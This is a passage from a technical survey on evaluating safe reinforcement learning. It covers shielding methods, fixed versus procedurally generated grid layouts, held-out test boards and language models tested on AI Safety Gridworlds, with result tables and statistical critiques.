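Their solution is a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the violations that would occur after an imagined future ends. The shield can then cover 30 steps while the world model imagines only 15. They also train a second policy solely to avoid violations, and the shield uses this policy whenever it overrides the agent. This works better than trying other actions one by one, because escaping danger can take several coordinated moves. With these changes, they no longer needed to introduce the shield gradually or punish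 the agent for overrides.

The new shield imagines 512 futures per step and lets the agent act only if at most five of them are unsafe. On two Atari games, it produced these results:

| Game | Violations in training, no shield | With shield | Best score, no shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| *Seaquest* | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

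Violations fell by 27% in *Assault* and 69% in *Seaquest*. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the reward in *Seaquest* as comparable, but the best score fell by 38%. They call the results preliminary. They trained only one copy of each agent, so we can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

### A budget for risk

*RECREG* (October 2026) keeps a separate backup policy and adds a limit on the risk over a whole episode, which a threshold for single actions doesn't control.

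Before each move, the shield estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. It allows the action if this probability is below the limit for that step. The limits add up to no more than the risk allowed for the episode. On Bridge Crossing, for example, the designer accepts a 5% risk over 400 steps, and dividing it evenly gives a limit of 0.0125% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the agent then stays within the 5% if the estimates are correct and the backup policy is safe enough from the start.

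Dividing the budget evenly across steps is usually too cautious, so the paper also describes a way to track how much of the budget remains. Its experiments with images instead use a limit of 1% per step, so the guarantee for the whole episode no longer holds.

The method has three versions, which differ in how they estimate the risk:

- The exact version receives the true probability of every outcome and can respect the limit from the first step.
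- The model-based version counts what happened after each action and estimates the probabilities from these counts. Its guarantee applies only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times.
- The model-free version learns the risk of each action directly, with no model of the environment. Its guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training.

The last two versions have to risk violations while they learn, just as the latent shield does.

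### A shield among the agent's actions

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (November 2026) splits the agent into two controllers. The regular controller picks a direction, and the emergency controller picks "Normal" or "Shield" mode. In Normal mode, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In Shield mode, that probability falls to 0.6, but the environment blocks any move that would end in an unsafe cell.

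The emergency controller learns to maximise the probability of staying safe for a long time, assuming that the regular controller makes the worst possible choice. It starts with no information about what the modes do and has to learn this from experience. The regular controller meanwhile learns to reach the goal quickly.

The test grid has 25 cells, three of them unsafe, and each method trained 100 copies for 150,000 steps. The new method's final policy had a violation probability of exactly zero, but a policy that always chose Shield mode would achieve the same without any learning. The test does show that the new method learned to use Shield mode and the two comparison methods often didn't, although all three had the same actions and safety information. The zero figure doesn't cover training, when the agent picked a random mode 10% of the time and could still enter unsafe cells.

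### Which agents can be ranked against each other?

The three versions of RECREG show how much a result can depend on information alone. In Mini Pacman, a small maze with one ghost and one piece of food, the agent earns 1 point for eating the food. Goodall and Belardinelli required the agent to avoid the ghost in 99% of episodes.

| Version | What it receives about the maze | Average reward | Safe episodes |
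|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Safety labels | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| Model-based | Safety labels | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| Exact | All outcome probabilities | 0.995 | 99.7% |

Only the exact version met the requirement, and it also earned the most reward. The gap between the best and worst safety scores comes mainly from what each version knew rather than from the shielding method. The model-free and model-based versions received the same information, so the difference between them reflects their methods. The model-based version was safer but almost never got the food.

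The agents in this section can be grouped in the same way:

| What the agent or its shield receives | Agents | What it still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and usually safety labels for visited states | Plain Dreamer, CPO, latent shielding, approximate shielding on Atari, model-free and model-based RECREG | What is unsafe, what actions do, and how to earn reward |
| The same, plus a mode that blocks unsafe moves | Coupled control and its two comparison methods | When to use the safe mode, and how to reach the goal |
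| A simulator that it can run ahead | Bounded prescience shielding | How to earn reward, and how to avoid dangers beyond the horizon |
| A complete model with all probabilities | Shields built with TempestPy, exact RECREG | How to reach the goal within the allowed risk |

Agents that learn a world model belong in the first row with CPO because they build the model from the same experience that CPO receives. Plain Dreamer also belongs there, since the 40-point penalty gives it much the same information as a safety label.

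A benchmark should rank agents only within a row. Agents in the first row have to commit violations to learn what is unsafe, and agents in lower rows can avoid those violations. A single ranking of all agents by training violations would usually put the agent with the most prior knowledge first, even if its learning method were poor. Comparisons between rows can still help a designer decide whether a simulator or a formal model is worth building.

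Goodall and Belardinelli compared two methods from the last row, exact RECREG and ProbShield, which are both shields that receive all the outcome probabilities. On Bridge Crossing, both met the 95% safety requirement, and RECREG earned an average reward of 1.000, compared with 0.933 for ProbShield. Since both had the same information, this difference is evidence about the methods.

In Visual Grid World, latent shielding should therefore be compared with plain Dreamer and CPO. Plain Dreamer is the better comparison because it has the same kind of world model and trained for the same number of steps. The simulator-based shield had no violations, which shows what is possible on these boards with perfect foresight, but none of the other three agents had that foresight.

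## What changes when the layout is generated afresh for each episode?

Visual Grid World has one version with a fixed layout and another in which a program generates the layouts. The unshielded agent commits about 2 violations per test episode on the fixed layout and about 34 on the generated ones. An agent can memorise a fixed layout, which may explain part of the difference, but the result also depends on how the program generates the layouts.

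### What a fixed layout allows

A fixed layout makes evaluation easy. Value iteration can find the best policy for a small board, so the evaluator can work out the highest possible reward and how much of it an agent has to give up to stay safe. Repeating runs also takes little effort, because every run uses the same board and no agent gets a harder one.

An agent can also exploit a fixed layout. On the lava world board, where the shortest safe path takes eight moves, it could memorise those moves and repeat them without using its observations. It would then have a perfect safety record without being able to recognise lava.

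Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, argue that an agent in island navigation can memorize a sequence of actions instead of learning which states are dangerous, because movement is deterministic and the goal is close to the start. They therefore made four versions of the board, with different starts, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode. The agent saw an image of the whole grid.

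A standard agent did badly on these boards. Early penalties for touching water lowered its value estimates almost everywhere, and it began stepping back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ran out. A second agent, which also received the distance to the nearest water, explored more of the board and learned the best policy. Both agents stayed out of the water, so their violation counts at the end of training would be nearly the same.

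Four boards are still few enough to memorise. If the agent can identify the board from the starting position, it can replay one of four lists of moves.

In the fixed version of Visual Grid World, the targets appear at random places, so a memorised list of moves would fail. However, an agent could memorise which of the 64 cells on an 8 by 8 board to avoid, then use its own position to avoid them without using the colour red. An evaluator could check for this by repainting the red cells in the floor colour after training. An agent with a memorised map would still avoid those cells, while one that relies on colour would walk into them.

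### The results on both kinds of layout

He and colleagues report these averages over five trained copies of each agent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Layout | Agent | Reward per test episode | Violations per test episode | Violations in all of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Latent shield | 15,067 (434) | 0.30 (0.76) | 1,262 (172) |
| Fixed | No shield | 13,148 (249) | 2.25 (1.60) | 2,306 (833) |
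| Fixed | Simulator-based shield | 12,468 (620) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Fixed | Constrained (CPO) | −2,925 (1,065) | 13.43 (19.25) | 16,455 (1,435) |
| Generated | Latent shield | 8,084 (2,221) | 4.50 (3.59) | 14,018 (1,852) |
| Generated | No shield | 6,825 (1,427) | 33.7 (16.28) | 15,309 (4,686) |
| Generated | Simulator-based shield | 1,938 (3,552) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Generated | Constrained (CPO) | −1,588 (2,051) | 19.60 (13.83) | 18,705 (3,756) |

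Compared with no shield, the latent shield reduces test violations about 7.5-fold on both kinds of layout, from 2.25 to 0.30 and from 33.7 to 4.50. During training, however, it cuts violations by 45% on the fixed layout but by only 8% on the generated ones.

That 8% difference could easily be due to chance. The two averages differ by 1,291 violations, and with five runs per agent, the standard error of the difference is about 2,250. On the fixed layout, the difference is 1,044 and its standard error is about 380. The results are decent evidence that latent shielding makes exploration safer on the fixed layout, but almost no evidence that it does on generated ones.

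The uncertainty in the test violations is harder to judge. Five non-negative averages with a mean of 0.30 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.67, reached when four of them are zero. The published figure is 0.76, so it probably describes the spread between individual test episodes rather than between the five trained copies. The 7.5-fold reductions are large, but the table doesn't show how much they vary between training runs.

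The shielded agent also earns more reward on both kinds of layout, for what seem to be different reasons. If the agents rarely stand still and each violation loses 40 points, the scores imply these numbers of targets per episode:

| Layout | Latent shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 154 | 136 |
| Generated | 87 | 86 |

The shielded agent collects more targets on the fixed layout. On the generated layouts, the two agents collect almost the same number, and about 90% of the difference in their rewards comes from the penalties that the shielded agent avoids.

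Whether the constrained agent commits fewer violations than the unshielded agent also depends on the layout. In testing, it commits about six times as many on the fixed layout but fewer on the generated layouts (19.60 against 33.7). The same reversal appears in training, where it commits 3.6 times as many violations per step on the fixed layout but about 40% fewer on the generated ones. Its reward is negative in both cases, so it is hardly the better agent. But a benchmark with only one kind of layout would have given a misleading picture of which method is safer.

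### Possible explanations

He et al. do not give the grid size, the density of unsafe cells or the generator's rules. They also do not say whether they held out the test layouts from training. Without these details, any explanation of the contrast is a hypothesis.

If a violation is a time step in a red cell, the shield's late start cannot explain all 14,018 violations on generated layouts. The shield is off for about 11,000 steps early in training, so at least 3,000 violations must have happened while it was running. The true number is surely much higher, since that minimum assumes the agent spent every unshielded step on red. A better schedule might still help. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-based Shielding*, describe these schedules as tricky to tune, and the only published test of this one used the fixed layout.

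A second possibility is that the shield takes longer to become accurate. The safety network can learn the positions of the red cells on a fixed board, but on generated boards these keep changing, so it has to learn the colour. The world model also has to fit each new arrangement into its 230-number description, whereas it can store a fixed arrangement in its weights. Until both have learned enough, the shield blocks some safe moves and allows some unsafe ones. This would explain why the shield makes little difference over the whole of training but a large difference at the end, and it seems the most likely of these explanations.

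The generated boards may also be harder, with more red cells or with red cells that block the way to some targets. An agent that never crosses red cells would then earn little, which fits the low and very uneven reward of the agent with the simulator-based shield. However, the latent-shielding agent collects about 87 targets with 4.5 violations, so red cells can't be blocking the way to most targets. The simulator-shielded agent's poor score could equally come from a world model that never learned to represent red cells.

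The reward table doesn't explain why violations rose on the generated layouts. Shortcuts through red cells gain the agents less there, so the rewards alone should have led to fewer violations.

Reporting the violations before and after episode 30, when the shield is fully on, would help separate these explanations. Training agents on several fixed layouts from the same generator would also help, because the present comparison has only one fixed layout, which might be an easy one.

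### How to build a generator

A generator for this kind of task needs only a few steps:

1. Draw the walls and unsafe cells from a stored seed, at a chosen density.
2. Place the agent and find every cell it can reach without entering an unsafe cell.
3. Place targets only on those cells.
4. Calculate the shortest path and the shortest safe path to each target, and save both with the layout.

The second step is a search that starts from the agent's cell, adds its safe neighbours, then their safe neighbours, and continues until none are left. It has to find every reachable cell, not just a route to the first target, because new targets keep appearing in Visual Grid World. If they appear only on reachable cells, the agent can always get from one to the next, because it can retrace its moves.

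A search that checks whether a layout can be solved has to use the agent's actual moves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows a lava board that looks impossible but can be solved because the agent can move diagonally. A search limited to four directions would have rejected it.

The designer could instead discard every layout in which some safe cell is out of reach. This lowers the average density of unsafe cells below its nominal value, such as 0.3, because crowded layouts fail the check more often than sparse ones. The designer should therefore record the actual number of unsafe cells in each layout.

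Generators commonly control the density of unsafe cells either by deciding separately whether each cell is unsafe or by placing an exact number of them. On a 64-cell board with density 0.1, the first method gives 6.4 unsafe cells on average, but often as few as 4 or as many as 9. The maze experiments in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) use the second method. The generator starts from an empty maze, adds one block at a time up to a fixed budget, and then places the agent and the goal. The same procedure works for lava and makes it easy to compare boards with, say, 5 and 10 unsafe cells.

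Storing the seed matters because the same settings can produce very different boards. Parker-Holder and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a simulated walking robot on terrain settings from an earlier method called POET. POET had kept the seed fixed and solved one terrain for each setting, while their robot faced a new terrain every time, so the success rates were not really comparable. Saving the finished board as well is safer, since a later version of the generator may turn the same seed into a different board. The layout seed should also be separate from the neural network's seed, so that every agent can face the same list of test boards.

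The difference between the two path lengths is the length of the detour an agent must take to stay safe. If it is zero, the agent loses nothing by staying safe. The path lengths would also help the evaluator interpret rewards. The fall from 15,067 to 8,084 points in Visual Grid World could mean that the agent performs worse on generated boards or that the targets there are further away. With the path lengths, the evaluator could compare each score with the best safe score on the same board.

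### How many layouts test the safety rule?

Suppose four cells lie between the agent and a target in the same row, and each is independently unsafe (red) with probability 0.1. The direct route is then clear on about 66% of boards (0.9⁴). An agent that ignores red cells and walks straight to the target is safe on all of those boards, so they don't test whether it avoids unsafe cells.

A higher density or a longer distance makes the test harder but also produces more impossible boards. The last column shows how often a target in a corner has unsafe cells on both sides, which leaves no safe route to it for an agent that can't move diagonally.

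| Density | Direct route clear, 4 cells between | Direct route clear, 8 cells between | Corner target cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 6% | 9% |

Boards with no red cell in the agent's way don't test whether it avoids red cells, so including them makes the agent look safer. If each cell is red with probability 0.1 and four cells lie between the agent and its goal, an agent that enters a red cell on 10% of the boards where one blocks its way will appear safe on 96.6% of all boards. The evaluator needs about 290 boards to get 100 with a blocked route.

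Whether the target shares a row or column with the agent affects what the layout tests. If the target is two columns across and two rows down, there are six shortest routes, and at a red-cell density of 0.1 at least one of them is clear on 97.5% of boards. An agent that ignores the red cells when choosing among the six still hits one 27% of the time. These boards test whether the agent recognises red cells, but they almost never test whether it will accept a longer route to avoid them. When the target is four steps away in a straight line, 27% of boards require a longer route.

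LavaGrid, from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), redraws the lava for every episode, but about 94% of boards contain none. An agent that ignored lava would therefore finish at least that share of its episodes without entering it. The researchers made lava rare deliberately because they wanted to study rare accidents.

LavaGrid also shows that generated layouts don't always prevent memorisation. The agent can't see the lava and instead receives a code for the current arrangement, so it can't apply what it learned about one lava cell to another and has to remember each dangerous move separately. The method that Shperberg and colleagues propose stores every fatal action in a table and blocks it from then on. It never repeated a mistake and was the only method to converge quickly on the best policy in the single-agent test. Two versions of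 a risk-averse method had even lower mistake rates, but only because they hardly moved.

### Trivial and impossible boards

Random generation becomes less reliable as a task gets more complicated. In *Adaptive Procedural Task Generation for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Fang, Savarese and colleagues (2020) built a 10-by-10 grid world with walls, lava, keys and doors. Each random task has 74 settings, 64 for the contents of the inner cells and 10 for the coordinates of the goal, keys and doors. They report that most random tasks are "completely infeasible or trivially easy". For example, lava can seal off the goal, or the goal can be next to the start.

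The lava grid that Parker-Holder and colleagues used is simpler, with 7 by 7 cells and 0 to 20 lava tiles. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and touching lava ends the episode. Some boards are still impossible to solve. If a program places 20 lava tiles at random on the 47 cells other than the start and the goal, a goal in the corner will have lava on all three neighbouring cells about 7% of the time, provided the start isn't one of them.

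ACCEL, introduced in the same work, edits boards instead of drawing each one from scratch. It starts with empty rooms, adds or removes a few lava tiles, and keeps a new board if the agent's *regret* on it is high. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a board and the return the agent gets. It is zero on an impossible board, because no agent could do better, and on a trivial board once the agent has mastered it. Boards with high regret are therefore possible but still too hard for the agent. The best possible return is usually unknown, so ACCEL estimates regret from errors in the agent's value predictions.

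After about 20 million training steps, the agents solved these shares of the test boards, averaged over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training boards | No lava | 10 lava tiles | 20 lava tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, binomial number of tiles | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.12 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.01) |
| Random, every number from 0 to 20 equally likely | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.15) | 0.23 (0.12) |
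| As above, but training only on high-regret boards | 0.96 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.06) |
| ACCEL | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.49 (0.07) | 0.35 (0.08) |

The first two rows differ only in how the generator chooses the number of lava tiles, but the success rate with 10 tiles is 0.12 in one and 0.33 in the other. A binomial number usually stays close to its average. If each of the 20 tiles were a coin flip, only 2% of the boards would have five or fewer lava tiles, compared with 29% when every number is equally likely, so the agent would have few easy boards to learn from. The standard error of 0.15 makes the comparison between the two rows uncertain, but the comparison is still a good reason to publish the exact rule rather than just the range "0 to 20".

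These success rates can't be converted into violation counts, because an agent fails if it touches lava or if it runs out of time. On boards without lava, the agents in the first row failed 19% of the time, and none of those failures can be violations. ACCEL's success rate of 0.49 with 10 tiles means that between 0 and 51% of its episodes ended in lava. Some failures may also have been on impossible boards, where standing still would have been the safe choice.

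Training on more random boards won't necessarily make an agent more robust. Jiang proves that training partly on random boards can favour policies that do well on typical unstructured boards but badly on the hardest ones. The possible worst-case loss shrinks as the share of random boards falls. He therefore recommends using random boards only to find difficult ones, and training the agent only on boards selected for high regret.

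### When the boards change during training

Adaptive generators such as ACCEL make the total number of training violations hard to interpret, because the boards change along with the agent. ACCEL's first boards have no lava, so the agent can't violate the safety rule there. Its later boards have more lava than those of the other methods.

For example, two agents each train for 3,000 episodes. For the first agent, a red cell blocks the direct route in 30% of episodes throughout training. When the cell is in the way, the agent enters it 40% of the time in the first 1,000 episodes, 10% in the next 1,000 and 2% in the last 1,000, for a total of 120 + 30 + 6 = 156 violations.

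For the second agent, the share of blocked routes rises from 0% to 30% and then 60%. If the agent learns nothing about red cells from the empty boards, it starts the second stage at the 40% rate and commits 0 + 120 + 60 = 180 violations. If practice on empty boards helps as much as practice with red cells, it commits 0 + 30 + 12 = 42. The average density is the same in all three cases, but the totals differ by a factor of more than four.

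Some generators keep tasks hard enough that the agent still fails at some of them. Fang and colleagues propose a generator that makes tasks as similar as possible to a difficult target task, while trying to keep the agent's average return at about 0.5 or higher. Early tasks put the goal near the start with few obstacles. As the agent improves, the generator moves the goal further away and adds walls, then a locked door and a key.

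In this grid world, reaching the goal earns 1 point, while hitting lava or a closed door loses 0.5 and ends the episode. Ignoring the small step penalties, an agent that averages a return of 0.5 and never runs out of time reaches the goal in two thirds of its episodes and hits lava or a door in the other third. As long as the generator holds the return at that level, the failure rate stays at about a third however skilled the agent becomes, so a flat violation curve would not show whether the agent is learning. The agent also spends half of its training on the difficult target task from the start, so the easy tasks don't prevent early accidents there.

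Some violations may not appear in the training data. ACCEL has the agent play each new board once to estimate regret on it, without learning from that episode. Parker-Holder and colleagues plot their results against the number of learning updates, so the horizontal axis doesn't count these trial episodes. That is reasonable for comparing how well agents learn, but a count of violations during training should include every episode the agent plays.

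The evaluator needs a fixed set of boards to see whether the agent is becoming safer. Fang and colleagues test their agent on the target task for 50 episodes after every 1,000 training steps. In a safety benchmark, the evaluator could do the same with a stored list of boards and report violations separately for each density and detour length. The evaluator could also count how often a red cell blocked the agent's way during training, and divide the number of violations by that count.

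Regret would also need a different definition if the aim were to find unsafe behaviour in Visual Grid World. On some boards, the policy with the highest return walks through a red cell. An agent that has learned this policy has zero regret, so a generator like ACCEL would drop the board as mastered. To keep such boards, the generator would have to check that a safe path exists and then select directly for violations.

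## Does safe behaviour carry over to new layouts and harder tasks?

An agent trained on generated layouts can encounter the same layouts again in testing, especially if the board is small. To find out whether its safe behaviour carries over to new layouts, the evaluator has to set some aside before training and use them only for testing.

### What held-out layouts measure

There are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place an agent, a lava cell and a goal on a 5 by 5 board. If a program draws a new arrangement for each of a million training episodes, the agent sees each one about 72 times, so it could in principle have memorised the right moves for every test board. Repeats are rare on larger boards, since even an 8 by 8 board with an agent, a target and six unsafe cells has about 250 billion arrangements.

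Training on a fixed set of layouts helps even on large boards, because the evaluator can then compare the violation rate on those layouts with the rate on held-out ones. A large gap means that the agent's safety depends on knowing the board. The evaluator can also repeat the training with 10, 100 and 1,000 layouts to find out how much variety the agent needs.

Held-out layouts can come from the same generator as the training layouts or from a different one. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between these two tests. In its navigation tasks, the goals and obstacles are near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. This is harder than testing on new layouts from the training generator, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

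The number of test layouts limits how small a difference the evaluator can detect. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 held-out grids with one episode on each, which is enough to measure a true violation rate of 2% to within about 0.9 percentage points. With 20 layouts, a single accident changes the result by 5 percentage points.

Training layouts can also end up in the test set by mistake. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which tests agents on visual driving tasks, reports its held-out results after a fix for a "seed leak" in one of its simulators.

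### Lava on unseen boards

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind on 5 by 5 grids. Each grid has one lava cell and one goal cell, and the agent sees it as a colour image. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, entering lava loses 1 point, and both end the episode. The episode times out after 50 steps with a reward of 0.

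In the "Full" version, the agent sees the whole board. In "Reveal", it starts with a 3 by 3 view and uncovers the rest as it moves. The researchers trained agents on sets of up to 1,000 layouts until performance levelled off. They then tested each agent for one episode on each unseen layout, with no further learning. They counted catastrophes (entering lava) separately from timeouts, which they considered acceptable failures.

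The standard agent used deep Q-learning, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the returns. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, it entered lava on some unseen boards from the same generator. None of the agents solved every unseen board, although they could perform perfectly on their training boards. Kenton and colleagues averaged the results over nine random seeds and published the rates only as curves, which are better for comparing methods than for reading exact percentages.

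Agents solved more boards in Full than in Reveal but entered lava about as often in both. This suggests that hidden lava wasn't the main problem. If the 3 by 3 view is centred on the agent, it always includes the four cells the agent could enter next.

Two remedies reduced the number of catastrophes:

- An ensemble of nine separately trained networks, which averages their predictions before choosing an action. In one published example, a single network preferred a move into lava, but the average of all nine did not.
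- A blocker, which is a second network trained on records of which actions led straight into lava. If it predicts that the agent's chosen action is too dangerous, the agent tries its next-best action. If every action fails the check, the episode ends.

With more than 100 training layouts, the agent that used the blocker solved fewer unseen boards than the standard agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker raised too many false alarms. Ending an episode early counts as an acceptable failure, so a blocker can lower the catastrophe rate just by ending many episodes early. Evaluators therefore also need to know the share of boards solved.

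*Seeing Before Colliding* has an example of the same problem. On unseen maps in one driving task, a standard constrained agent had a catastrophe rate of 2%, compared with 8% for the paper's own method, but the constrained agent hardly moved. Its average reward on these maps was about 0.10, compared with about 40 in training. The difference in catastrophe rates was also too uncertain to rank the methods, partly because only two copies of the constrained agent were tested.

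### When the mistake comes before the lava

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The agent must run and jump to a coin without falling into lava. It sees 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers trained five agents on each set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, then combined the five either by majority vote or by averaging their policies.

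This time, the ensembles did not significantly reduce catastrophes, though they helped slightly with 10 training levels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did worse than the standard agent. The published CoinRun experiments don't include a blocker.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between a mistake and the resulting accident explains the difference. On the grid, the agent enters lava one step after choosing the wrong action. In CoinRun, it may jump at the wrong moment and land in lava several steps later, with no way to save itself in mid-air.

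A blocker that learns only from immediate outcomes would treat such a jump as safe, much as a shield with a short horizon misses a delayed danger. On the grid, the network only has to recognise lava in the next cell, but to judge the jump correctly it has to predict where the agent will land, which depends on the width of the gap and the agent's speed.

Delay also makes the task harder for an ensemble. Averaging helps when the agents make different mistakes, but if all five learned to judge jumps from the same few levels, they may well misjudge an unfamiliar gap in the same way.

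But the two experiments differ in more than delay. On the grid, a timeout is 1 point better than entering lava. In CoinRun, both end the episode with a reward of −5, so, discounting aside, an agent that can't judge a gap gains nothing by waiting at the edge instead of jumping. The CoinRun experiment also used a different learning algorithm, fewer training levels and smaller ensembles.

The researchers then tested whether an ensemble could at least warn a human. Their warning signal combined the average of the five agents' value predictions with their disagreement. With 10 training levels, including the disagreement made it easier to predict a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less for catastrophes up to 10 steps away or with more training levels. This supports the explanation based on delay, but it also makes the warning less useful, because one step before the accident the agent is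 probably already in the air, where a human who took over the controls could not save it.

### A single training layout

The lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a harsher test. The agent trains on one layout, in which a bridge crosses a lake of lava, and is tested on layouts where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues chose not to add more training layouts because the test layouts would then have been of a familiar kind.

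They describe two kinds of policy that could pass. One checks the lava's position at every step and steers around it. The other stays as far from the lava as possible on the training board, which leaves some margin if the lava moves.

Neither the Rainbow agent nor the A2C agent learned a policy that uses the lava's position to avoid it. On the shifted boards, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. This is unsurprising, since a memorised route earns as much reward in training as such a policy.

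The average scores don't show how often each agent entered lava. If no episode reached the goal and a death in lava scored about −55, then about 61% of Rainbow's episodes and 48% of A2C's ended in lava, and the rest timed out with a score of −100. A2C may therefore have been safer than Rainbow, despite its lower average score.

### Language models on the same boards

In their 2026 retest, Çağatan and Zhao gave the boards to language models as text maps. They told each model its symbol and its four possible moves, but not the goal, the rewards or the dangers. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps on each task.

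| Model | Island navigation (maximum about 45) | Lava world (maximum about 40) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 |

These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The contrast between scores on the two boards is more informative, because the same model could be almost perfect on one and fail badly on the other.

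The averages in the last column mostly combine successes worth about 40 points with deaths worth about −55. On that assumption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached the goal in about half of its episodes, and the two GPT models in about a fifth. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged below −56 in four of its five batches of episodes, with very little variation. The penalty for a timeout is only 50 points, so it must have walked into the lava almost every time.

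The failures seem to have a different cause from those in 2017. The language models hadn't trained on the original board, so they had no old route to repeat when the bridge moved. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini identified the lava, moved below it and headed right to get past. It then miscounted its column, placed itself under the gap while it was still under lava, and moved up. In another episode, it went around the same lava and reached the goal in 10 steps. The model could apparently plan a safe route but couldn't reliably work out its position in a block of text.

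Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, three of the four sizes averaged almost exactly −52 on the lava world, which is the score for walking straight into the lava in two moves. After training, all four sizes did well. But the lava world has only three versions, the original and one shift in each direction, so a model can succeed without learning a general rule about lava.

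On island navigation, the smaller models mostly failed even after training. They treated water as the goal, probably because both end the episode. They also lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering. The largest model reached the real goal reliably in only one of its three training runs.

This reversal is probably due in large part to the published code's visible reward, which includes a 50-point penalty for lava but none for water. The untrained models' scores on island navigation fit this explanation, as they averaged between −2 and −8, far too high to include a 50-point penalty for drowning. The two boards therefore differ in their training rewards as well as their layouts, so comparing them can't show whether one kind of danger is easier to learn than the other.

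### Learning about a new board on arrival

All the agents so far had to act safely on a new board without practising there. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) test agents that get several episodes to improve. The agent's network stays fixed, but it receives a record of the agent's earlier moves, rewards and costs on the board, which it can use to choose better actions.

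One of their tasks is DarkRoom, a grid on which the agent can't see the goal or the obstacles. Goals and obstacles are near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. The agent may have to hit an obstacle to discover it, so it gets a budget for the cost of collisions in each episode.

The researchers trained the agent to imitate a teacher that explores more when it has more budget left. Showing the agent the teacher's behaviour under many budgets, instead of one fixed budget, improved its reward on the DarkRoom test boards and reduced its costs.

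Kwon and colleagues then added a correction that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The correction becomes stronger after an episode that exceeds the budget and weaker after one that stays below it. It reduced the average cost in all five tasks tested, but also reduced the final reward in four of them. Like the blocker, it predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can't anticipate a delayed accident. They also point out that it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget.

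### Do methods keep their ranking on harder tasks?

A method's good results on held-out grids may not carry over to larger tasks, which can change more than the layout. If grid results do predict performance on larger tasks, a method that beats another on a grid should usually beat it on those tasks too.

In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) compare six methods for following temporal-logic instructions. They rewrote all six in one code base so that the methods share as much as possible. One environment is LetterWorld, a 7 by 7 grid on which the agent has to visit some letters and avoid others. Another is a simulated robot arm that has to reach some coloured zones and avoid others. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over ten trained copies, with 95% confidence intervals.

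| Method | LetterWorld | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL, filtered observations | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.27 |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.45 ± 0.22 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.00 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.17 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| LTL2Action | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |

The best and worst methods are the same on the grid and the arm, but the order in between changes. GCRL-LTL is slightly ahead of StructLTL on the grid and far behind it on the arm. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.7, although seven entries are too few to estimate it well. Grid scores were good for identifying the weakest method here, but using them to choose between the middle methods could easily have led to the wrong choice.

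Unlike the others, the top method also has a hand-written filter that reduces its observations to what it should reach and what it should avoid. Without the filter, it falls from 1.00 to 0.45 on the arm but only from 0.99 to 0.93 on the grid, so testing only on the grid would miss most of the value of this prior information.

Methods can also do worse when there are more kinds of things to recognise. When Jackermeier and colleagues added more kinds of zone to the arm task, every method without the filter got worse, even though the test tasks stayed the same. Visual Grid World has only one kind of unsafe cell, so it can't reveal this weakness.

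*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) introduced the arm environment that Jackermeier and colleagues later adapted. In its tests, DeepLTL completed 98% of familiar arm tasks and 95% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 51% in the table. The two benchmarks use different task sets and code, so some of the apparent drop from grid to arm may come from these differences rather than from the difficulty of controlling an arm.

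### More violations on longer and more visual tasks

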